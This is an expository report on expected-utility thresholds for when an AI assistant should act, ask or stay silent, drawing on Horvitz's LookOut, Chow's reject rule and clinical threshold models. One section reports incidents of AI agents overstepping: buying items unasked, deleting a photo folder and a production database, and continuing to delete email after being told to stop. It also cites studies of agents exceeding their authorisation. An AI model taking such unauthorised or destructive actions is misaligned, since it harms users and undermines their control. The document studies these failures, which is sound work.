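# When an AI assistant should act, ask or stay silent: setting expected-utility thresholds under unequal costs of error

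## The choice between acting, asking and staying silent

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the user or the software may take the next step in a task. Most programs wait for a command, but a mixed-initiative assistant may also act on a guess about what its user wants, so its designer has to decide how likely the guess must be to be right before the assistant acts on it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a method. The designer assigns a value to each possible outcome of each option, and the assistant weights those values by the outcomes' probabilities and chooses the option with the highest average.

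Suppose an office worker opens an email from a colleague who wants to go over the budget tomorrow afternoon. An assistant with access to the worker's calendar can add an appointment, ask whether the worker wants one, or do nothing.

All of these can go wrong. The user may have already settled the meeting by phone, or may not intend to go. A calendar window that opens over the message is then a nuisance, and an appointment that the software saves unprompted is worse, because it blocks an afternoon that is actually free. Unwanted help of this kind is a *false alarm*. Silence avoids false alarms, but a user who wanted the appointment must then make it by hand, and may forget to. This failure to provide wanted help is a *miss*. Asking inconveniences the user either way, because a user who wanted the appointment has to say yes before getting it, and a user who did not has been distracted from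 the email for no benefit.

### Probability, utility and expected utility

The assistant cannot observe what the user wants, only signs of it. The *goal probability*, *p* for short, is the system's probability, given what it has observed, that the user wants the action it is considering. A *p* of 0.6 for the budget email means that, among many emails that look like this one to the software, the user would want an appointment for about six in ten. (This holds only if the software's probabilities match what users turn out to want, which takes separate work to establish.)

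*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. The scale is arbitrary, as it is with temperature, and only the distances between outcomes matter. *Expected utility* is the average utility of an option, weighted by probability. For acting at once it is

*p* × (utility of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of acting when the user does not).

The same sum, with different utilities, gives the value of asking and the value of staying silent. The table shows the calculation for the budget email, using invented utilities.

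| Option | Utility if wanted | Utility if not wanted | Expected utility at *p* = 0.2 | At *p* = 0.6 | At *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.3 | 0.8 | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | **0.78** | 0.87 |
| Act at once | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.68 | **0.92** |

With these utilities, the assistant should stay silent when the probability *p* that the user has the goal is below 0.25, ask when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. At 0.6, the user probably wants the appointment, but the assistant should still ask before opening the calendar, because a question secures most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm. Following the rule can still lead to a bad result on any one occasion. An assistant that acts whenever *p* is 0.9 will raise a false alarm one time in ten, and the expected utility of acting already includes the harm from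 those errors.

### The dispute over agents

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz, is the classic application of this calculation to software. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was responding to a dispute among interface designers. Some wanted to build agents, programs that sense what a user is doing and act on the user's behalf. Others preferred direct manipulation, in which the user does everything by pointing at visible objects and sees the result at once.

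In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated the two approaches at a pair of conference sessions. Ben Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems with rapid, incremental and reversible actions. He argued that people want to predict and feel in control of what a system does, and that they will take responsibility for the outcome only if they can. During one debate, a colleague of Maes's took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most came out blurred because the camera focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman found this amusing but relevant, because automatic help does not always do what its user expects and takes some knowledge to use well.

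Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory replied that people have too much to keep track of and will have to delegate. Even if a car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would rather have a mechanic do it. But she also called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and wanted users to be able to hand over tasks without feeling out of control. This delighted Shneiderman, who said Maes's last slide could have been his own.

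So the two sides were closer than the title of their debate suggests. Neither gave a rule for when an agent should take the initiative and when it should leave the user alone, but Horvitz did. He also declined to take a side, both in the paper and in a companion essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, and looked for ways to combine automation with direct manipulation.

The paper opens with twelve design principles, a few of which bear on the choice between acting, asking and staying silent. Software should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals and base the decision to act on expected costs and benefits. When a key uncertainty remains, it should ask, taking into account the cost of bothering the user needlessly. Because the software will sometimes choose badly, users also need a quick way to call up the service or dismiss it themselves. Failing to offer help then does little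 harm, since the user can get it with one click.

### How LookOut worked

Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a prototype that ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Microsoft Research describes the project as an early exploration of machine learning in such services on its page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz demonstrated LookOut in a television commercial in 1998.

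When a user opened a message, LookOut used the header, subject line and body to compute the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It did this with a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz's team trained the first version on about 1,000 messages, 500 relevant to the calendar and 500 irrelevant. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which weights each feature of a text to best separate the two groups. The team also added features chosen specifically for scheduling.

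Classifiers of this sort usually label the text itself, but LookOut's categories described whether the user would want to schedule or review a calendar for an email. The difference matters because a message can be full of dates and times and still require no action.

LookOut then compared the probability with two thresholds. Below the lower one it waited while the user carried on with Outlook. Between the two it asked. Above the upper one it analysed the message again to find a date and time, using the date of sending to work out what "tomorrow" meant, then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The user could correct the entry before saving it.

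LookOut could ask its question in an ordinary dialog box or, in another mode, through an animated character that spoke aloud. The character accepted "yeah", "sure" or "do it" as consent, and if told "go away" it nodded and vanished. If nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and left. In a third, manual mode, LookOut did nothing until the user clicked its icon. Users of that mode could have a red check mark appear whenever the software would otherwise have stepped in, which is an easy way to see what a pair of thresholds would do before letting the software act on them.

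The classifier kept learning during use. If the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a relevant example for later training.

The utilities behind the thresholds were less well founded than the probability. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own and have the software compute new thresholds, or they could set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz remarks that thresholds set directly still imply utilities. Someone who moves the upper threshold to 0.8 has in effect judged, probably without realizing it, that the extra harm of an unwanted action over an unwanted question is four times the harm of delaying a wanted action by asking first.

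Horvitz gives neither the default values nor the classifier's error rate. The only user studies in the paper concern the timing of help. He reports no trial of whether the thresholds served users, so it is unclear whether people using LookOut at its default settings were better off than people who made their own appointments. The paper shows how to compute a choice from six utilities and a probability, but not how to obtain good utilities.

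### From opening a calendar to sending, buying and deleting

The worst LookOut usually did was open a window that the user had to close. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat Horvitz's analysis as the classic case but divide the options for language-model agents into silence, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a suggestion or a draft. Acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something outside the conversation. By that division, LookOut's unsaved appointment was assistance, so a wrong guess did little harm.

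People now let AI agents book restaurants, plan trips and sort inboxes, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when such agents guess wrong, drawing on 695 incidents from two public databases. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A user asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. An agent running on OpenClaw kept deleting messages from a Gmail inbox after being told repeatedly to stop, and a coding agent erased a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

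These reported cases don't show how often agents fail, but they do show what has changed since LookOut: nine seconds gives a person no chance to notice, stop or undo a failure. Wang and colleagues argue that this chance depends on how much the agent completes between the points where the user is involved.

In the table's terms, the utility of an unwanted action has dropped. Suppose the assistant answers the budget email by accepting the meeting and copying in a client, and that doing this unasked has a utility of −5, compared with 0.2 for opening the calendar unasked. At a goal probability of 0.9, the expected utility of acting falls from 0.92 to 0.40, well below the 0.87 for asking. The assistant would now need a probability above 0.98 to justify acting, even though its estimate of what the user wants is as good as before.

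Acting without permission can count as a loss even when it causes no damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks an agent only to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some on its own, and they all happen to be unimportant. Zhang and colleagues hold that the agent has still done wrong, since the user did not authorise it. A designer can account for this by giving unauthorised actions a low utility even when they turn out well. Tang and colleagues prefer to remove such actions from the comparison, so that no expected benefit can justify them. Their approach is safer where the limits of permission are clear, but when the user's instruction is ambiguous, somebody still has to judge how likely it is that the user meant to allow the action.

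There is some support for having an agent with such powers always ask. Zhang and colleagues ran four language models through 286 simulated tasks in several configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs, and the agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of them. The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the rest. This is an association, so the questions may not have caused the difference. The simulated user was also ideal, in that its policy was to refuse any proposal that went beyond the request.

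Real users often approve actions that go beyond what they requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. People who decided on each action individually, without setting rules first, blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreaching actions. Asking protects users only to the extent that they consider their answers, and the 0.6 and 0.9 in the table depend on the assumption that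 those answers are right.

Users also complain of too many questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,623 failures that people had described in Reddit communities about AI. In 4.2% of them, an agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2%, an agent asked when it should have gone ahead. These figures are not a sound basis for estimating the ratio of the two errors' costs or frequencies. When Mittal and colleagues showed scenarios of each kind of failure to 73 experienced users, the share who had encountered a failure was unrelated to its share of the Reddit reports. Misses, where an assistant stays silent although its help was wanted, are even harder to count, because the assistant usually gets no sign of the error.

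Whoever sets thresholds for such an assistant therefore has to value the outcomes of acting, asking and staying silent separately for each kind of action, weighting failures as users do. They also need an estimate of the probability that a user has a given goal, and it has to match how often users turn out to have that goal. The thresholds are calculated from the values, and the assistant compares the estimated probability with them to choose an option. A trial with real users then tests whether the resulting behaviour leaves them better off.

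## Deriving the thresholds from the costs

Horvitz assigned a utility between zero and one to each of the six outcomes of acting, asking and staying silent, and drew the expected utility of each option as a line on a graph. The thresholds are the probabilities at which the lines cross. The height of the lines depends on all six utilities, but the crossing points depend on only four differences between them. A designer who works with the differences has fewer numbers to find and gets a short formula for each threshold.

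### Measuring outcomes against silence

The four outcomes of acting and silence yield two differences.

- The *benefit of a right action*, *B*, is the utility of acting minus the utility of silence when the user wants the action.
- The *loss from a wrong action*, *L*, is the utility of silence minus the utility of acting when the user does not want it.

The two outcomes of asking yield two more.

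- The *delay cost*, *c*₁, is the utility of acting at once minus the utility of asking first when the user wants the action.
- The *needless-question cost*, *c*₀, is the utility of silence minus the utility of asking when the user does not want it.

In the table for the budget email, *B* is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, *L* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, *c*₁ is 0.1 and *c*₀ is 0.2. All four are normally positive. If *L* were negative, the user would be better off with the action even when they did not want it, and the assistant could act without estimating a probability.

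Silence now has a value of zero whatever the user wants, and the other options are better or worse than that.

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if not wanted | Expected value relative to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | *B* − *c*₁ | −*c*₀ | *p*(*B* − *c*₁) − (1 − *p*)*c*₀ |
| Act at once | *B* | −*L* | *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* |

Subtracting the expected utility of silence from all three options doesn't change which one is best, because at any goal probability *p* the amount subtracted is the same for each. In the row for asking, the assumption is that the user answers correctly and the assistant then does as it is told.

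The examples below use *B* = 1, *L* = 1, *c*₁ = 0.2 and *c*₀ = 0.1 unless stated otherwise. Setting *B* to 1 only fixes the unit. With the other values, a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, asking first loses a fifth of the benefit, and a needless question does a tenth of the harm of a wrong action.

### The three thresholds

Suppose first that the assistant can't ask. Acting and silence are equally good when the expected value of acting is zero:

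*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* = 0

*pB* + *pL* = *L*

*p** = *L* / (*B* + *L*)

This is the *action threshold*, which is 1/2 = 0.50 in the example. Only the ratio of *L* to *B* matters, so if a wrong action loses four times what a right one gains, *p** is 0.8 whatever the unit.

Now add the question. Asking and silence are equally good when the expected value of asking is zero:

*p*(*B* − *c*₁) − (1 − *p*)*c*₀ = 0

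*p*(*B* − *c*₁ + *c*₀) = *c*₀

silence–ask threshold = *c*₀ / (*B* − *c*₁ + *c*₀)

In the example this is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The last comparison is between asking and acting:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *p*(*B* − *c*₁) − (1 − *p*)*c*₀

*pc*₁ = (1 − *p*)(*L* − *c*₀)

ask–act threshold = (*L* − *c*₀) / (*L* − *c*₀ + *c*₁)

In the example, the threshold is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The middle line of the derivation shows the tradeoff between acting and asking. If the user wants the action, acting at once avoids the delay of asking. If not, acting does the harm of a wrong action instead of the smaller harm of a needless question.

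On a graph, with *p* running from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, silence is a flat line at height zero. The line for acting starts at −1 on the left and climbs to 1 on the right, crossing the silence line halfway. The line for asking climbs less steeply, from −0.1 to 0.8. It rises above silence at 0.11 and stays on top until the line for acting overtakes it at 0.82. The best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest there. (In Horvitz's version the line for silence slopes downwards, because he plots the utilities as they are, but the crossings fall at the same probabilities.)

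### When asking is never the best option

Asking is not always worth including. The probability to check is *p**, where acting and silence are both worth zero and the assistant has most to gain from an answer. Since *p** is *L*/(*B* + *L*) and 1 − *p** is *B*/(*B* + *L*), asking is worth more than zero there if

*L*(*B* − *c*₁) − *Bc*₀ > 0

*Lc*₁ + *Bc*₀ < *BL*

*c*₁/*B* + *c*₀/*L* < 1.

It is enough to check whether asking is the best option at *p**. Silence beats asking by *c*₀ at *p* = 0, and acting beats asking by *c*₁ at *p* = 1. Because each option's expected utility is linear in *p*, if asking is no better than silence at *p**, it is no better than silence anywhere between 0 and *p**. By the same reasoning, it is no better than acting anywhere between *p** and 1.

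The condition adds two fractions: the share of the benefit that the user loses by having to answer first, and the harm of a needless question divided by the harm of a wrong action. In the example they add up to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so asking is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. At *p**, the expected utility of asking is 0.35 higher than that of acting or staying silent.

When the sum is 1 or more, the assistant should drop the option of asking and use *p** alone. This can happen because the matter is urgent or because the action is trivial. Software that might silence a ringing phone during a talk gains little by asking first, since most of the benefit is gone by the time the user answers. An unwanted highlight on a date in a message bothers the reader about as little as a question would, and probably less.

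The formulas still produce numbers when the condition fails, which can mislead a programmer. If *c*₁ rises to 0.6 and *c*₀ to 0.5, their sum is 1.1. The silence–ask threshold is then 0.56 and the ask–act threshold 0.45, so they are in the wrong order. A program that stays silent whenever *p* is below the silence–ask threshold will do nothing at *p* = 0.53, although acting is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.50.

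### What moves each threshold

The silence–ask formula doesn't contain *L*. Making wrong actions worse therefore raises the ask–act threshold and leaves the silence–ask threshold where it was.

| *L* | Action threshold *p** | Silence–ask threshold | Ask–act threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

An assistant that asks first never takes the wrong action, provided the answer is right, so the harm of a wrong action has no bearing on whether to ask or stay silent. When an assistant moves from opening calendars to sending emails, the greater danger is a reason to ask where it used to act, but no reason to say nothing where it used to ask. (A failure weight λ would have exactly this effect if it multiplied *L* and nothing else.)

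A larger benefit *B*, by contrast, lowers the silence–ask threshold but does not affect the ask–act threshold. Raising either of the two costs of asking narrows the range in which the assistant should ask, because it raises the lower threshold and reduces the upper one. If both costs were zero, the thresholds would be 0 and 1, and the assistant would ask about everything it was not certain of.

These values change with the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is worse for someone who is concentrating on another task, and less bad on a large screen, where it covers less of what the user is looking at. He suggests that getting no help when it is wanted is worse for a user in a hurry. If the assistant can only act or stay silent, the threshold for acting is therefore higher when the user is concentrating and lower when the user is in a hurry.

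The option to ask complicates these effects. A question also interrupts someone who is concentrating, so *c*₀ rises along with *L*, and the assistant should stay silent more often. Hurry raises *B*, which is a reason to ask in cases where the assistant would otherwise have stayed silent. Hurry favors acting without asking only if it also raises the delay cost, as it probably does.

### More than three options

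An assistant may also be able to prepare a draft, or to act in several ways that differ in risk. Tang and colleagues generalise the calculation to any finite list of options. They write the expected value of option *i* as *u*ᵢ + *pd*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is its value when the user has no need of it and *d*ᵢ is how much the value rises if the user does. Each option is again a straight line, and options *i* and *j* cross at

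*p* = (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / (*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ).

For silence, *u* and *d* are both zero. For acting, *u* is −*L* and *d* is *B* + *L*, which gives back *p**.

Taking the highest line at each probability gives a chain of straight segments called the *upper envelope*. The best option changes only where two segments meet. Crossings below the envelope do not affect the choice.

Suppose the assistant can also leave an unsaved draft, worth 0.9 if the user wants the action and −0.3 if not. The line for the draft starts at −0.3, has a slope of 1.2, and crosses the lines for asking and acting at 0.67 and 0.875. The assistant should now stay silent up to 0.11, ask up to 0.67, leave a draft up to 0.875 and act above that. Asking and acting are still equally good at 0.82, but a draft is better than both there. If an unwanted draft were worth −0.6, some other option would always be better than a draft, and the three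 original ranges would return.

Tang and colleagues also give a condition under which a rising goal probability never moves the best choice back to a less intrusive or risky option. The condition is that the slopes *d* never decrease when the options are listed from least to most intrusive or risky. It holds in this example, where the slopes for silence, asking, the draft and acting are 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 2. Tang and colleagues rightly do not assume that asking, assisting and acting always come in that order. A question that interrupts the user can do more harm than a draft that waits in a folder. If the draft is also more useful when the user wants help, the assistant has no reason to ask.

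They also warn that a fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help is not optimal in general. It is optimal only if the advantage of stepping in rises with that probability and the other features of the action are held fixed or properly averaged over. For example, at a goal probability of 0.85, if *L* is 1, acting is worth 0.70 and asking 0.67, so the assistant should act. If *L* is 5, acting is worth 0.10, so it should ask. An assistant that always acts above 0.82 would wrongly act in the second case.

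The thresholds apply to the probability that the user wants the specific action the assistant is about to take, because *B* is the benefit of the right action, not of any action in the right category. If an assistant is 90% sure that the user wants an appointment for an email, but gets the date right in only seven of ten such cases, the probability that the user wants the appointment it is about to enter is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is well inside the range for asking.

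Some costs arise whether or not the user wants the help. If an assistant must read private documents before acting, the loss of privacy lowers *B* and raises *L* by the same amount. A privacy cost of 0.1 moves *p** from 0.50 to 0.55. Silence can also have extra value, because an assistant that waits may learn something and step in later. Tang and colleagues include this value in their full model, but the single-decision formulas omit it unless the designer adds it to the utility of silence.

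### Declining to guess

The same mathematics is much older than LookOut. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some blurred by worn type or electrical noise. Such a machine can name the character or reject it, leaving it for a person to read. Chow set a cost for each result in advance and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost.

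*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two classes when a mistake in either direction costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. The machine should reject when the probability of the positive class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, and otherwise choose the more likely class. These limits are the silence–ask and ask–act thresholds with *B* and *L* set to 1 and both question costs set to *c*. The condition for asking becomes *c* < 0.5, because guessing at random between two classes has an expected cost of 0.5.

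Chow's rule also covers a choice among many possible answers. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which the system should reject (here, by asking) when the expected loss of its prediction is at least the cost of rejecting. Suppose an assistant gives Tuesday a probability of 0.5, Wednesday 0.3 and Thursday 0.2. If a wrong day costs 1 and a question costs 0.2, picking Tuesday has an expected cost of 0.5, so the assistant should ask.

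A designer who can't put a number on the cost of a question can instead choose how often the assistant asks one. Chow (1957) also considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that the error rate follows from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. A designer who believes that users will put up with a question on one email in ten can start from that rate and see how many errors remain.

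This derivation assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Classification with Rejection* points out that the system only needs to know which side of a threshold the probability is on. With *c* at 0.2, for example, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice because both are on the same side. But errors near a threshold can change the choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and supports this with results from remote-sensing images.

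### Unequal costs and a common baseline

Chow's two-class rule assigns the same cost to both mistakes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the case where the costs differ, as when a bank lends to someone who defaults or rejects someone who would have repaid. Elkan's threshold for choosing between two classes is equivalent to *p** = *L*/(*B* + *L*), but he writes it in terms of four costs. He also warns about how people assign those costs.

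Elkan's example is the cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. He objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. The table counts the profit missed by refusing a good customer as a loss, but omits the profit earned by lending to one. If the bank gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 5 on each default, one customer of each of the four kinds leaves it 4 worse off, and four customers who borrow and repay leave it 4 better off. The difference is 8, but the published table gives 6.

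The lending threshold is 5/6 with or without this mistake, because the mistake shifts the costs of lending and refusing equally when the customer is good. Counting the same benefit twice does change the threshold. If a designer scores a wanted action as +1 and silence in the same situation as −1, *B* becomes 2, and the action threshold in the running example drops from 0.50 to 0.33. Elkan recommends measuring benefits relative to the situation before the decision. For an assistant, that is the same as measuring them relative to silence, as long as silence changes nothing.

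Elkan also allows the costs to vary from case to case. In his example of credit card payments, the card company earns 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate payment and loses all of it when it approves a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. For a payment of *x* dollars, *B* is 0.02*x* + 20 and *L* is *x* + 20. The company should approve a $10 payment if the probability that it is legitimate is above 0.60, a $100 payment above 0.85 and a $1,000 payment above 0.96. An assistant that shops for its user also needs a threshold that rises with the price.

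A designer can make a classifier account for such costs by changing either its training data or its threshold. Most classifiers choose whichever class has a probability above 0.5, and Elkan proved how much to multiply the number of negative examples by to make that cut-off act like a different one. For *p**, the multiplier is *L*/*B*. But he argued that this has little effect on the standard learning methods he examined, and recommended training on the data as they are, estimating the probability and applying the threshold afterwards. This also suits an assistant because the designer can change *L* for a new kind of action without retraining.

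### When the answer can be wrong

The closest match to acting, asking and staying silent is in medicine, where a doctor who suspects a disease can treat the patient, order a test or do neither. In a 1975 article, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered treatment without a test. According to *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, Pauker and Kassirer defined the benefit as the gain in utility from treating a patient who has the disease and the cost as the loss from treating one who does not. These are this report's *B* and *L*.

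*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the test and derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. The thresholds depend on the test's risks and its reliability. The formulas for an assistant have so far taken reliability for granted.

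*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the algebra. Kohn counts the cost of the test, *T*, for every patient tested, then adds the harm to sick patients whom the test misses and to healthy patients whom it wrongly identifies as sick. If the test is never wrong, the lower threshold is *T*/*B* and the upper threshold is 1 − *T*/*L*. These are the same as the assistant's thresholds when both question costs equal *T*.

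*L* also enters the lower threshold if the test can be wrong, or if users approve actions they do not want, as the participants in Yan's simulated day often did. Suppose users say yes to a fraction *f* of the actions they do not want. Each needless question then adds an expected loss of *fL* to *c*₀, so the designer can replace *c*₀ with *c*₀ + *fL* in all the formulas. With *f* at 0.1, the silence–ask threshold in the running example rises from 0.11 to 0.20, or to 0.43 if *L* is 5. The finding that worse errors leave the lower threshold unchanged therefore holds only if users reliably reject actions they do not want.

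Kohn's formulas also assume that a test result is either positive or negative, but many tests give a graded result. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that reducing a graded result to two values makes the range for testing too narrow, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Likewise, a question with several possible answers can be worth more than the yes-or-no formulas imply.

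Doctors have found the thresholds hard to use, mainly because the costs are hard to state. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, propose starting from the probability and calculating how large *B* must be relative to *L*. At a probability *p*, acting is justified only if *B* is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times *L*. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease, the doctor only has to judge whether failing to treat would be at least four times as bad as treating needlessly. An assistant's designer can do the same with a few typical cases before assigning any utilities.

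Working backwards from thresholds to costs also exposes disagreements about how bad each error is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that asked health professionals at what probability of tuberculosis they would start treatment and then calculated the threshold from the harms. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 professionals gave a typical threshold of 25%, while the calculated thresholds were between 2.0% and 5.9%. A 25% threshold implies that missing a case is three times as bad as treating a healthy person, whereas the calculated thresholds imply that it is 16 to 49 times as bad.

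De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may give extra weight to harm they cause by treating. A calculation based on deaths and illness leaves out this extra weight. The evidence for this is mixed. In a study of 28 professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% the professionals had stated. In the South Asian study, including them lowered the threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%.

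## Measuring what each kind of error costs the user

Setting the thresholds requires values for *B*, *L*, *c*₁ and *c*₀. The proactive agent in *PRISM* (2026) uses the costs of a false alarm and a miss to decide whether to step in, and the assistant in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) weighs the cost of silence against the cost of intervening. How well such rules work depends on how accurate these costs are.

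Only the ratios matter, so a designer can set *B* to 1 and look for the other three. Users can compare outcomes directly, say what they would pay, or rate imagined systems, and the designer can also watch what they choose. (Some designers have a language model rate the costs instead.)

### Asking users to trade one outcome against another

The quickest method is to ask: "How many appointments that you wanted would the assistant have to add unasked to make up for one that you did not want?" For a user who answers *n*, that many benefits equal one loss:

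*nB* = *L*

*L*/*B* = *n*

*p** = *L* / (*B* + *L*) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

An answer of 4 gives an action threshold of 0.8, and an answer of 9 gives 0.9. The user doesn't have to think about probabilities, and a rough answer is often good enough. For example, "between five and ten" puts the threshold between 0.83 and 0.91. The method works less well for very harmful actions, because few people could say whether *n* is 100 or 1,000. Those values give thresholds of 0.990 and 0.999, and at the second the assistant may be wrong only a tenth as often.

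We can find the costs of asking with two more questions. Suppose the user says that 20 needless questions are as bad as one wrong action, and that having to confirm five wanted appointments cancels out the value of one. If *n* is 4 and *B* is 1, then *L* is 4, *c*₀ is 4/20 = 0.2 and *c*₁ is 1/5 = 0.2. The silence–ask threshold is 0.20 and the ask–act threshold is 0.95.

The designer can check these answers by asking the user how many needless questions they would accept in return for one question about an appointment they did want. The earlier answers imply four, since (*B* − *c*₁)/*c*₀ = 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the user says one instead, the answers conflict, and the designer should point this out and ask again.

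A question that asks users how bad an error would be has to make clear what happens if the assistant does nothing. When the assistant makes an appointment, it saves a few seconds if the user would have made it anyway, but if the user would have forgotten, it saves them from missing the meeting. The question should also describe a specific error, since an unwanted appointment that the user spots immediately is much less harmful than one that makes them turn down other work.

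Counting is also valid only if harms add up, and they may not. Ten needless questions in one afternoon could be far worse than ten spread over a month. And a user who answers 10 may already be weighting failures more heavily than successes. Multiplying *L* by a failure weight λ would then count that extra weight twice.

Medical researchers have tried asking about regret instead. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) argued in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* that people routinely violate expected utility theory and that methods for eliciting their preferences should allow for intuition. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* describes a web tool for decisions about hospice care. Patients rate their regret on two scales from 0 (no regret) to 100 (maximum regret), one for wrongly acting and one for wrongly failing to act.

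If a user rated an unwanted email 80 and a missed one 20, the designer could take *L*/*B* to be 4. Rating is easier than counting, but the scale stops at 100, so someone who has rated a missed email 50 can't rate any wrong action as more than twice as bad, even the deletion of their family photographs.

### Reading the costs back from a threshold

As with the doctors' thresholds for treating tuberculosis, a threshold that a user has chosen implies a ratio of costs:

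*L*/*B* = *p** / (1 − *p**)

A threshold of 0.99, for example, implies that a wrong action loses 99 times what a right one gains.

Decision curve analysis uses this ratio to value predictions. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006. The method multiplies the false positives by the odds at the threshold, *p**/(1 − *p**), and subtracts the result from the true positives.

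The same sum lets a user check a threshold against examples. Suppose a user picks 0.8, and the designer shows them a month in which the assistant would have added 24 wanted appointments and 6 unwanted ones. A threshold of 0.8 treats one unwanted appointment as cancelling out four wanted ones, so the month's total is 24 − 6 × 4 = 0, the same as with no help. If the user would clearly have preferred the help, 0.8 is too high.

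When the assistant can ask, the two thresholds aren't enough to determine the three cost ratios. Thresholds of 0.20 and 0.95 fit the costs above, where *L* is 4 and *c*₁ and *c*₀ are both 0.2, but they fit equally well if *L* is 1.19, *c*₁ is 0.05 and *c*₀ is 0.24. The difference matters only when the assistant has to decide without asking, perhaps because the user is driving. The action threshold is then 0.80 with the first set of costs and 0.54 with the second. A designer who lets users set both thresholds, as Horvitz did in LookOut, therefore needs one more answer from them, such as *n*.

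### Asking what users would pay

Money is a common unit for different kinds of harm. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) measured the cost of an interruption as the number of dollars a user would pay to avoid it, and found that users were comfortable giving such figures.

Researchers filmed two office workers over the shoulder for five hours each, in one-hour sessions, while software logged their computer activity, calendars, nearby sounds and whether they were looking at the screen. The workers then watched the tapes and marked each stretch of time as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. Each level had a dollar value, which could differ by type of interruption, such as a phone call or a visual alert.

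Horvitz and Apacible don't report the dollar values, but suppose an alert costs a worker $1.00 at a high-cost moment, $0.40 at a medium-cost one and nothing at a low-cost one. If the software assigns these levels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected cost of an alert is $0.62.

The software identified the correct level 73% of the time for one worker and 64% for the other. Always guessing each worker's most common level would have scored 53% and 37%. The software may be less accurate on a new day's work, because it was tested on random two-second slices of the same tapes it was trained on, often only seconds away from the training slices.

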